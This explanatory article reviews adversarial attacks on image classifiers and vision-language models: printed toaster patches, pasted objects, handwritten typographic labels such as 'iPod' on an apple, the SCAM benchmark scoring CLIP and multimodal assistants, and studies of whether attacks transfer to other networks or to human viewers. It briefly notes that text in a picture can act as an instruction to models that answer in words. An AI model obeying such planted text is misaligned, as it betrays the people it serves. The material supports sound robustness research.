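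Brown and colleagues used five convolutional networks: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They trained one patch on all five and averaged its success across them. They trained another on a single network and tested it on that network. To see how a patch performed on a network it wasn't trained on, they trained one on four networks and scored it on the fifth. The control was an ordinary picture of a toaster.

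For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places into 400 test photographs and counted how often "toaster" was the top label. They published the results only as curves. The trained patches produced that label far more often than the toaster picture did. Reliably fooling an unseen network took a much larger patch than an attacker with full access to a network needs to make it give any wrong label to a single picture.

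The toaster picture is an informative control because "toaster" would be a correct label for the pasted object. Its poor score suggests that the networks usually still label the main subject when a small toaster appears in the scene. But Brown and colleagues compared a patch that had been optimised at length with a toaster picture that had not. The best of many toaster pictures, chosen by the same test, would have been a stricter control. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a later benchmark of patches optimised on several networks, also measures accuracy with random patches, which shows how much accuracy is lost from covering part of the picture.

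In a real-world test, Brown and colleagues printed a patch on a standard colour printer and laid it on a table beside a banana. VGG16 labelled the scene "banana" with 97% probability before they added the patch, and "toaster" with 99% afterwards. As with the panda and the gibbon, the two percentages belong to different labels. Since "banana" started at 97%, "toaster" started at 3% at most. Its probability therefore rose by at least 96 percentage points, or at least 33-fold, and its log-odds rose by at least 8.1.

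VGG16 was one of the five networks the patch was trained on, so the banana scene doesn't test whether the patch works on other networks. The printed patch had some effect on Demitasse, a phone app that Brown and colleagues had not trained against, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They had not adjusted its colours for printing, which may have weakened it. They advise keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright. A version disguised as a tie-dye peace sign kept much of the patch's effect.

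They suspect that the patch works because ImageNet photographs may contain several objects but have only one correct label, so a network has to learn which object stands out most. An optimised patch can stand out more than any real object. If so, a program that labels each object separately should label the patch a toaster and still label the banana correctly. They did not test this prediction.

### A baseball beside a grey whale

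A person can also work out what to add by studying the network. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded its activations at one random spot in each. They arranged the records on a flat map with similar ones close together, laid a grid over the map and averaged the records in each cell. They then computed a picture that would produce each average, and estimated which labels the average supports by multiplying each activation by the rate at which it raises a label's logit.

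To compare "grey whale" with "great white shark", they arranged these small pictures by how much more each supported one label than the other. One picture on the shark side resembled both the red stitching of a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. In a map of a later layer, the same pattern supported the labels for various balls, especially "baseball". If the network used one detector for both the stitching and the shark's mouth, pasting a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale should make the network more likely to label it a shark.

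It did. With a small baseball in the picture, the top label changed from "grey whale" to "great white shark". As Carter and colleagues enlarged the ball, the top label changed again, to "baseball". Invented logits for three labels show how this can happen:

| Size of the baseball | Logits (whale, shark, baseball) | Grey whale | Great white shark | Baseball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 3, −2 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.03% |
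| Small | 4, 6, 4 | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% |
| Large | 2, 9, 10 | 0.02% | 26.9% | 73.1% |

The shark's logit rises at each step, but its probability falls at the last one because the logit for "baseball" rises faster. A picture of a real object also raises the logit for that object's own label. Brown and colleagues' training avoids this problem because a patch scores worse if it raises another label's probability at the expense of "toaster".

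Two other pairs gave similar results. Adding a picture of a steam locomotive to a "snorkel" photograph shifted the classification towards "scuba diver", apparently because the network used its locomotive detectors to recognise air tanks. Adding noodles to a "frying pan" photograph shifted it towards "wok", though less effectively. Carter and colleagues suspect that the training photographs showed more noodles in woks than in frying pans.

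They then tested ten such additions on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant original label. The network returned the target label for about two in five. When they chose the best of the four corners and the best size for each photograph, this rose to about one in two, partly because they had more attempts. They also compared each addition with a patch of random noise, to check that the addition wasn't merely hiding the original object.

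These rates are for chosen pairs of related labels on one network, so they can't be used to predict how often the approach would produce an arbitrary label. Carter and colleagues describe trained patches as far more effective. The whale experiment is valuable mainly because people predicted the result from the network's internal patterns before they altered the photograph.

### The word "iPod" on an apple

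A handwritten word can steer CLIP's classification of an image. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) found many units in CLIP's image network that respond to one subject in several forms. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* attributes this sensitivity to written words to captions on the web, which often repeat the words visible in a picture instead of describing what it shows.

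Goh and colleagues therefore stuck wrong handwritten labels on everyday objects. Their best-known example is an apple with a piece of paper reading "iPod". The probabilities usually quoted for "iPod" are 0.4% without the paper and 99.7% with it, which give these gains:

| Measure | "iPod" on the apple |
|---|---|
| Absolute gain | 99.3 points |
| Relative gain | 249-fold |
| Log-odds | −5.5 → +5.8 (+11.3) |

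The relative gain is almost at its ceiling of 250 for this baseline, and it is also sensitive to rounding. A baseline shown as 0.4% can be between 0.35% and 0.45%, which puts the relative gain between about 221 and 285, while the change in log-odds stays between 11.0 and 11.7.

In another example, Goh and colleagues wrote "pizza" eight times across a photograph of a chihuahua. The probability of the label "pizza" rose to 83.7%, and that of "chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%. "Pizza" had not been among the nine most likely labels for the original photograph, the ninth of which had a probability of 1.9%, so its probability rose at least 44-fold.

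If the writing had raised only the logit of "pizza", every other label would have kept about a sixth of its probability, and "chihuahua" would have ended at 2.9%. "French bulldog" and "Italian greyhound" also fell about twice as far as this would explain. "Pretzel" rose from at most 1.9% to 2%, even though "pizza" had taken most of the probability. The writing therefore strengthened food labels in general and weakened dog labels.

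Goh and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and put the text in the same eight places on each one. The rates below come from a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on top of CLIP's image network with a fixed list of labels.

| Text added | Target label | Pixels changed | Targeted success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
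| shark | Great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The researchers didn't count photographs that already had the target label, so an attack that did nothing would score zero. "Meow" and "$$$" both worked, which shows that the text doesn't have to spell out the label. But the researchers found these texts by looking for units that respond to particular words and by searching the label names for effective ones, so the success rates are for words that work unusually well. They report no control with a neutral word in the same eight places.

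Text can also push CLIP towards the right answer. In *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 pictures. With the correct name on every picture, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. Even with the correct name in place, small pixel changes could flip the label, and a second sticker could flip it back.

### How the list of labels sets the baseline

Adding other phrases to the list or removing them changes the probability of "iPod" but not CLIP's logit for it, so the baseline probability depends on which phrases are listed. The next table uses invented values of e^z for the apple, chosen so that the full list gives the percentages usually quoted.

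| Phrase | e^z without the paper | e^z with the paper |
|---|---|---|
| iPod | 4 | 997 |
| Granny Smith | 860 | 1 |
| Pizza | 0.04 | 0.1 |
| All other ImageNet labels together | 135.96 | 1.9 |
| An apple with a note reading "iPod" | 40 | 9,000 |

Without the last phrase, the values add up to 1,000 in both columns. Different lists then give these probabilities for "iPod":

| Phrases offered | Before | After | Absolute gain | Relative gain |
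|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ImageNet labels | 0.4% | 99.7% | 99.3 points | 249 |
| Granny Smith, iPod | 0.46% | 99.9% | 99.4 points | 216 |
| Pizza, iPod | 99.0% | 99.99% | 1.0 point | 1.01 |
| All ImageNet labels and the apple with a note | 0.38% | 10.0% | 9.6 points | 26 |

"iPod" gets 99% on a bare apple when "pizza" is the only alternative, and it would get 100% on any picture if it were the only phrase. In the last row, the longer phrase gets most of the probability, so a writer could report a 249-fold or a 26-fold gain for the same piece of paper.

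The ratio between the probabilities of two phrases doesn't depend on the other phrases in the list. In this example, "iPod" starts with 1/215 of the probability of "Granny Smith" and ends with 997 times as much. For CLIP, the change in the difference between the two logits (here 12.3) is therefore a better measure than either gain in probability. This measure still depends on the wording, because "iPod" and "a photo of an iPod" have different logits.

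### Misleading text since 2025

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection of real photographs with misleading words, but it has only two labels per picture. Its 1,162 photographs show 660 kinds of object, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside a note reading "taxi". The notes use 206 different words. For a control, the researchers covered the writing with the colour of the note, leaving the note blank. In a third version, they typed the word back in.

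They tested 99 image-text encoders such as CLIP and 12 models that answer questions in words. Each had to choose between the object and the written word. The table gives the share of pictures on which a model did not choose the object, calculated from its accuracy. For the last six models, that share includes answers in the wrong format, which were fewer than 1% overall.

| Westerhoff and colleagues | Word covered | Handwritten word | Typed word |
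|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ResNet-50 (OpenAI) | 2.2% | 63.4% | 77.6% |
| CLIP ViT-L-14-336 (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 66.2% | 73.6% |
| SigLIP ViT-B-16 | 0.8% | 18.6% | 24.6% |
| LLaVA 13B | 1.1% | 42.0% | 44.6% |
| LLaVA 34B | 1.0% | 15.2% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.6% | 18.3% | 16.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.8% | 11.9% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7% | 8.9% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Handwriting lowered the accuracy of the 99 encoders by 26 percentage points on average, and typed words lowered it by 36. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that typed words are a good stand-in for handwriting. That holds for the models that answer in words, but typed words are a stronger attack on the encoders.

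If an encoder ranks the written word first among 1,000 labels, it also ranks it above the object's label, but the reverse is not necessarily true. The targeted success rate on a longer list that includes both labels can therefore be no higher than these figures. Both OpenAI encoders in the table rank the written word above the object's label more often than the 50% expected from random guessing.

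The same ViT-B-16 design kept between 68% and 92% of its answers correct on the handwritten pictures, depending on its training data. It kept 71% correct after training on a collection that contained only picture-caption pairs an OpenAI CLIP model had scored as good matches, compared with 89% after training on the unfiltered version. Such a filter probably favours pictures whose captions repeat the visible words, which would teach the new model to rely on reading as well.

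All the LLaVA models use the ViT-L-14-336 encoder from the table, but the 34B version followed the handwriting much less often than the encoder did on its own. Westerhoff and colleagues attribute this to its larger language model. Size alone isn't enough, since a 90-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than LLaVA 34B. Putting a more resistant encoder into a LLaVA model gave no clear improvement. The newest commercial model tested, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025, so these rates may not hold for later models.

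Other researchers are looking for the parts of CLIP that process written words. *Dyslexify* (2025) presents a gradient-free defence, and *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) identifies components that mainly encode written words. Intervening on those components, without further training, substantially improved object labels on pictures with misleading text. It also improved the answers of several larger models that use encoders of this kind. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) argues that Dyslexify's search becomes less reliable in deeper networks, and proposes a method that needs no labelled pictures. In models that answer in words, text in a picture can cause a wrong label and can also act as an instruction, as *QuISE* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier attacks.

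### Whether the new label is an error

The argument for calling "iPod" an error is that ImageNet's labels name objects, and the object is an apple with a word on a piece of paper, not a music player. Westerhoff and colleagues asked their question-answering models which entity the picture depicts, so "taxi" is a wrong answer for a clock, however large the note with that word is. People can name what they see despite a conflicting word. Goh and colleagues compare CLIP's behaviour with the Stroop effect, in which people take longer and make more mistakes when they name the ink colour of a word that spells another colour. CLIP, which can't take longer over harder cases, had a very high error rate on such words.

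The argument against calling this a mistake is that CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and someone who posts a photograph of an apple with a large "iPod" sign on it may well write "iPod" in the caption. If the list of labels contains only object names, CLIP can't return "an apple with a note", so choosing "iPod" doesn't show that it mistook the apple for a music player. Soon after the apple picture appeared, users found that adding phrases about written text to the list often restored a sensible answer, though not for every picture.

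This defence works better for CLIP with a list of phrases than for the linear probe. The probe was trained on photographs with object labels, not captions, yet it still returned "waste container" for 95.4% of the pictures with "trash" written on them. However, its only input was the output of CLIP's image network, and training on ordinary ImageNet photographs does little to teach a probe that a written word can be misleading.

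Adding a baseball to the whale photograph can produce either a label that describes part of the picture or one that describes nothing in it. "Baseball" is a fair description, and a person who saw a large ball in front of a whale might choose it too. "Great white shark" is wrong, because the picture contains neither a shark nor the word. "Toaster" is also wrong for the printed patch, but would have been right for the toaster picture used as its control.

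Whether a label is wrong for someone who relies on it depends on how they use it. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) tests printed stickers on a household robot that uses CLIP to recognise objects. If someone asks such a robot for an iPod and it brings an apple with a sticker, "iPod" was the wrong label, even if it would have made a reasonable caption.

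## Whether a higher target score means that anyone else can see the target

When an attacker alters a photograph until CLIP matches it with "toaster", the photograph's similarity score for that word rises. This is weak evidence that the photograph now resembles a toaster, because the attack was designed to raise that score. In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou (2026) tested whether a separate network also detects the target in such pictures.

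Yang and Zhou attacked six image-text encoders: ordinary CLIP, four versions of CLIP with additional adversarial training (FARE, TeCoA, PMG and TRADES), and SigLIP, which has a different training objective. They altered ImageNet photographs under budgets of 4/255, 16/255 and 64/255, with 300 pictures for each combination of encoder and budget. They then evaluated the altered pictures with a ResNet-50 that had ordinary training on ImageNet's 1,000 labels and was not used in the attack. They preregistered the study, fixing their predictions and analysis before the main runs.

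The attack took 20 steps to minimise

$$-0.4\,\cos(\text{picture},\ \text{target phrase}) + \lambda\,\cos(\text{picture},\ \text{original phrase})$$

where cos is the cosine similarity between two embeddings. The weight λ is 0.5 while the encoder still returns the original label and 0.1 once it doesn't. The attack therefore puts more weight on removing the original label at first, and more on adding the target afterwards.

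### Subtracting the gains of labels nobody chose

For each picture, Yang and Zhou started from the judge's logits and calculated a margin for the target label a:

$$m_a = z_a - \ln\Big(\frac{1}{999}\sum_{c \neq a} e^{z_c}\Big)$$

The second term is the log-mean-exp of the other 999 logits, which is the logarithm of the average of their exponentials. The usual target margin subtracts only the highest rival logit. The margin here equals the target label's log-odds plus a constant, ln 999 (about 6.9), so a margin of zero corresponds to a probability of 0.1%, and any change in the margin equals the change in log-odds.

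They then subtracted the margin on the unaltered picture from the margin on the altered one. Part of the result, D, may come only from a weaker original label, so they calculated the same change for 16 randomly drawn labels, leaving out the target and the original label, and subtracted the mean:

$$S_a = D_a - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{a'} D_{a'}$$

They call S the independent target evidence. Here is a small example with only four labels, in which "bus" and "frog" stand in for the 16 random labels:

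| Label | Logit before → after | Margin before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (original) | 8 → 6 | not needed | not needed |
| Teapot (target) | 1 → 4 | −5.9 → −1.0 | +4.9 |
| Bus | 2 → 3 | −4.9 → −2.0 | +2.9 |
| Frog | 0 → 1 | −6.9 → −4.1 | +2.8 |

The margin for "teapot" rose by 4.9 and those for "bus" and "frog" rose by about 2.85 on average, so S is about 2.1. Using logits instead gives nearly the same result, because the logit for "teapot" rose by 3 and the other two by 1. The judge still returns "dog", even though S is positive.

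Yang and Zhou call this control a shuffled target. They score other labels on the same picture instead of making a new one. The control can't fully correct for a target label whose score rises on altered pictures regardless of which label the attacker aims at. But all six encoders went through the same procedure, so this effect is unlikely to explain large differences between them.

### Half of a real target as the reference level

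To give the numbers a scale, Yang and Zhou blended real photographs of the target into the source pictures at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. In a 50% blend, every colour value is the average of the two photographs, so a source value of 200 and a target value of 100 give 150. The judge's evidence for the target rose at every step.

Yang and Zhou used the 50% blend to set the reference level at 5.37, and fixed it before attacking the encoders in the main study. An encoder passes if its mean evidence is at least 5.37 and its confidence interval lies above zero. Evidence of 5.37 means the target's odds grew about 215 times as much as those of a typical other label.

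The level is uncertain, since the same blend gave 5.71 on 250 held-out pictures and 4.65 when Yang and Zhou repeated the measurement on another set. The level also doesn't mark the point at which the judge recognises the target. Blending half of a real target into the held-out pictures raised the share with the target in the judge's top five labels by only 32 percentage points.

### High similarity with little evidence

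The next table gives the results at 64/255. Yang and Zhou ran two studies, and the second added three encoders. For encoders covered in the first study, the table gives the similarities from that study, which hardly changed in the second.

| Encoder | Similarity to target | Evidence, first study | Evidence, second study | Target in judge's top five, first study | Target in judge's top five, second study |
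|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| FARE | 0.38 | 3.40 | 3.29 | 19.0% | 18.0% |
| TeCoA | 0.32 | 5.24 | 4.98 | 29.3% | 26.7% |
| PMG | 0.32 | – | 4.90 | – | 26.3% |
| TRADES | 0.32 | – | 4.30 | – | 21.3% |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | – | 0.35 | – | 1.3% |

Ordinary CLIP reached the highest similarity, 0.49, while real photographs and their matching phrases averaged only 0.267 on the version of OpenCLIP that Gupta and colleagues tested. Yet the judge detected very little of the target in these pictures. In the first study, it ranked the target in its top five for four of the 300, or 1.3%. Random ranking would do so for 0.5%, and would reach four or more of 300 about 7% of the time. The mean evidence of 0.79 was still clearly above zero, so the attack had a small effect on the judge.

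TeCoA's similarity was 0.32, but its evidence was 5.24, and the target was among the judge's top five labels for 88 of the 300 pictures. That is nearly 60 times the chance rate and close to the rate for the half-blended photographs. But if the target started at 0.0001% and the typical other label didn't change, evidence of 5.24 would raise the target's probability to only about 0.02%. The evidence also varied a lot between pictures, with a standard deviation of 4.4.

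At 16/255, evidence was between 2.3 and 3.2 for the four adversarially trained encoders, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for ordinary CLIP. At 4/255, it was below 0.4 for all six encoders. Evidence was higher for the adversarially trained encoders in all eight comparisons with ordinary CLIP that Yang and Zhou had planned at the two larger budgets. This fits the earlier finding that slightly robust surrogates transfer better, but Yang and Zhou did not measure which visual features caused the difference.

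No encoder reached the frozen reference level. TeCoA came closest, missing it by 2.4% in the first study. If the level were set at the repeated measurement of 4.65, TeCoA would have passed in both studies, and so would PMG. Yang and Zhou treat these three results as inconclusive, which seems right when the level varies by about 15%.

A stronger attack might have reached the level, so they also tried two standard attacks with 100 steps each on a separate set of pictures. On ordinary CLIP at 64/255, projected gradient descent raised the similarity from 0.49 to 0.63, but the evidence fell from 0.75 to 0.61. On TeCoA, it raised the similarity from 0.32 to 0.45, and the evidence fell from 5.02 to 4.59. The original 20 steps gave the most evidence in five of six comparisons. A better attack may still exist, because resizing or shifting the picture during an attack often helps a chosen label to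 transfer, and standard versions of these attacks don't do this.

### When similarity predicts evidence

Within a single adversarially trained encoder, similarity was somewhat useful. Yang and Zhou ranked the pictures once by their gain in similarity and once by the judge's evidence, then calculated the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Encoder, first study | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 |
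|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| FARE | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| TeCoA | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

On TeCoA, the judge tended to find more evidence in pictures with a larger gain in similarity, though with many exceptions. On ordinary CLIP, the gain in similarity did not predict what the judge would find.

Comparing encoders by their similarity scores worked even less well. In the first study, ranking the three encoders by similarity gave the exact reverse of ranking them by evidence, but with three encoders this happens by chance one time in six. Yang and Zhou had registered a prediction that the reversal would hold for all six encoders, and it didn't. The correlation was +0.03, mainly because SigLIP had both the lowest similarity and the least evidence. Without SigLIP the correlation was −0.7, but excluding it after seeing the results would have changed the registered prediction.

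They advise researchers to make claims about similarity only for the encoder they attacked, and to add at least one independent judge. Researchers should first check that the judge recognises real targets, then use blended pictures and shuffled targets to give its scores a scale. They also want researchers to describe the attack and compare it with stronger standard ones. For adversarially trained encoders, they recommend testing at the budget used in training and just beyond it.

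These results come from one preprint and one dataset, a 100-label subset of ImageNet. The study used finished encoders instead of training copies that differed only in adversarial training, so it can't show that adversarial training caused the difference. Yang and Zhou also could not confirm which budget FARE's makers had used. With a vision transformer as a second judge, the encoders ranked in the same order at the two larger budgets. But both judges were classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels, so their agreement doesn't establish that a person would see the target.

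### A glimpse of an altered cat

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. The label pairs were cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. For each photograph, they computed a change of up to 32/255 that made ten convolutional networks assign the other label of the pair. Two networks not used in the calculation returned the target label between 57% and 89% of the time.

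A photograph appeared for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flickering black-and-white patterns that cut short further processing. The participant then pressed one of two buttons. Participants make some errors after such a short glimpse, even on unaltered photographs, so small effects become measurable.

As a control, Elsayed and colleagues flipped the computed change upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped change has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the animal or vegetable underneath. It changed the labels given by the two held-out networks in at most 1.5% of cases.

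People's error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the targeted change than with the flipped one. The targeted change may have made a cat look more like a dog, or it may have covered the parts that identify a cat. A later cat-and-dog test with no time limit gives some support to the second explanation, since people got 13.5% of targeted pictures wrong, compared with 8.9% of controls.

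In a further condition, neither answer was correct. For example, participants saw a photograph of an aeroplane, altered by 40/255 towards "dog", and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". Because both answers were wrong, a loss of picture quality couldn't favour either label, and a change with no effect would give the target label 50% of the choices. People chose the target label significantly more than 50% of the time for all three pairs, most clearly for spiders and snakes. When Elsayed and colleagues divided the answers by speed, the bias was significant only among the faster ones.

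### Two versions of the same picture, with no time limit

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports this glimpse experiment again as its Experiment 1, so that result isn't an independent confirmation. The paper's new experiments used smaller budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they wanted and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. About 390 people took part in each experiment. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals for the average over all four budgets.

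| Experiment | One version | Other version | Choices above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Cat altered to be more cat-like to the networks | Same cat altered to be less cat-like | 3 to 5 points |
| 3 | Another object altered towards "cat" | Same object with that change mirrored | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | Another object altered towards "cat" | Same object altered towards "truck" | 5 to 7 points |

Each experiment has a weakness that another avoids. In Experiment 2, people might have picked the sharper cat. In Experiment 3, the targeted change distorted the picture more visibly than the mirrored one, although Veerabadran and colleagues found that this didn't explain the choices. Experiment 4 used the same pair of pictures for two questions. In some blocks people chose which looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. A general preference for the sharper or more distorted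 version can't explain why the answers changed with the question, though either question is odd when both pictures show an omelette.

The bias grew with the budget. At 2/255, participants in Experiment 4 chose the version that matched the target 52% of the time. If all four budgets had the same number of trials, the other three must have averaged roughly 56% to 59% to produce the overall result. A neural network that wasn't used to compute the changes chose the matching version 85.3% of the time at 2/255.

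The type of network used to compute the changes made little difference when people judged each type separately, with 51.5% for convolutional networks and 52.5% for transformers. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed pictures from the two types side by side, with changes of up to 16/255, people more often found the transformers' picture closer to the target. The transformers' changes followed the edges of objects more closely, which correlated weakly with people's choices (0.16).

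### What 52 per cent can support

People would score 52% if the alteration decided their answer on 4 of every 100 trials and they guessed on the other 96. They would also score 52% if it influenced them slightly on every trial. By the same arithmetic as in the first case, the network's 85.3% corresponds to the alteration deciding the answer on about 71 of every 100 trials.

Each participant made 96 scored choices, or about 24 per budget. Someone with a true rate of 52% would pick the target 12.5 times out of 24 on average, instead of the 12 expected by chance, which is too small a difference to detect in one person. With nearly 400 people, the average is precise enough to rule out chance. The small p-values therefore show that the bias is real but don't measure its size.

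The result is evidence that changes which move networks towards "cat" also make people slightly more likely to answer "cat" when they have to choose. It doesn't show that anyone saw a cat. When participants labelled a single altered picture, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16/255. Both papers raise the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the politician look more trustworthy, but neither tested this.

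The choice of answers can also create agreement between people and a classifier. If the only options are "fire engine" and "frog", most people will choose "fire engine" for a red blotch. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to strange pictures, including ones that resemble television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. When they controlled for the selection of pictures and answer options, agreement fell to near chance.

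No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have directly repeated the experiments with subtly altered photographs. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries* (2025) is related, but it created ambiguous pictures to steer individual people's choices. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) used brain scans to compare network models of brain regions that respond to faces, bodies and scenes, and didn't ask people for labels.

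### Larger effects from adversarially trained networks

The effect on people can be much larger when the changes come from an adversarially trained network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered animal photographs towards each of eight other animal labels. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine labels, so guessing would pick the target about 11% of the time. After a correction for inattentive answers, they chose the target label 60% of the time when the changes came from a suitably trained ResNet-50.

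The budget was a Euclidean distance of 30, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 20/255 per value if spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 values, but single pixels could change far more. As a control, Gaziv and colleagues used the same budget to blend in real pictures of the target, and people's choices stayed at the baseline. Changes made using an ordinary ResNet-50 had no targeted effect on people either. This is compatible with the 52%, because an experiment with nine labels could easily miss such a small bias.

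With these pictures, it is hard to say what counts as a mistake. In a related untargeted test at the same budget, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original label. If nine in ten viewers no longer see a dog, it is doubtful that "dog" is still the correct label, and the network's new label may be a fair description of the altered picture. In the earlier glimpse experiment, the changes generally left the label clear to anyone with time to look, so people's wrong answers were easier to call mistakes.

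Adversarial training still doesn't guarantee that people will agree with a network's labels. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two adversarially trained classifiers disagreed, for example with one favouring "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched their choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority vote of other viewers matched them 85.0% to 86.8%.

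The average of about 50% follows from the design, because the two classifiers always gave opposite answers and every human answer therefore matched exactly one of them. One classifier could still have scored much higher than the others. Reznik and colleagues calculated that a classifier that judged the pictures as people did would have scored over 85%, but none of the four stood out in this way.

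Their test of 17 other adversarially trained classifiers doesn't have this constraint, because those models weren't used to make the pictures. The models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, compared with 81.3% agreement between two people. The classifiers that best resisted small changes didn't agree with people any more often than the rest.
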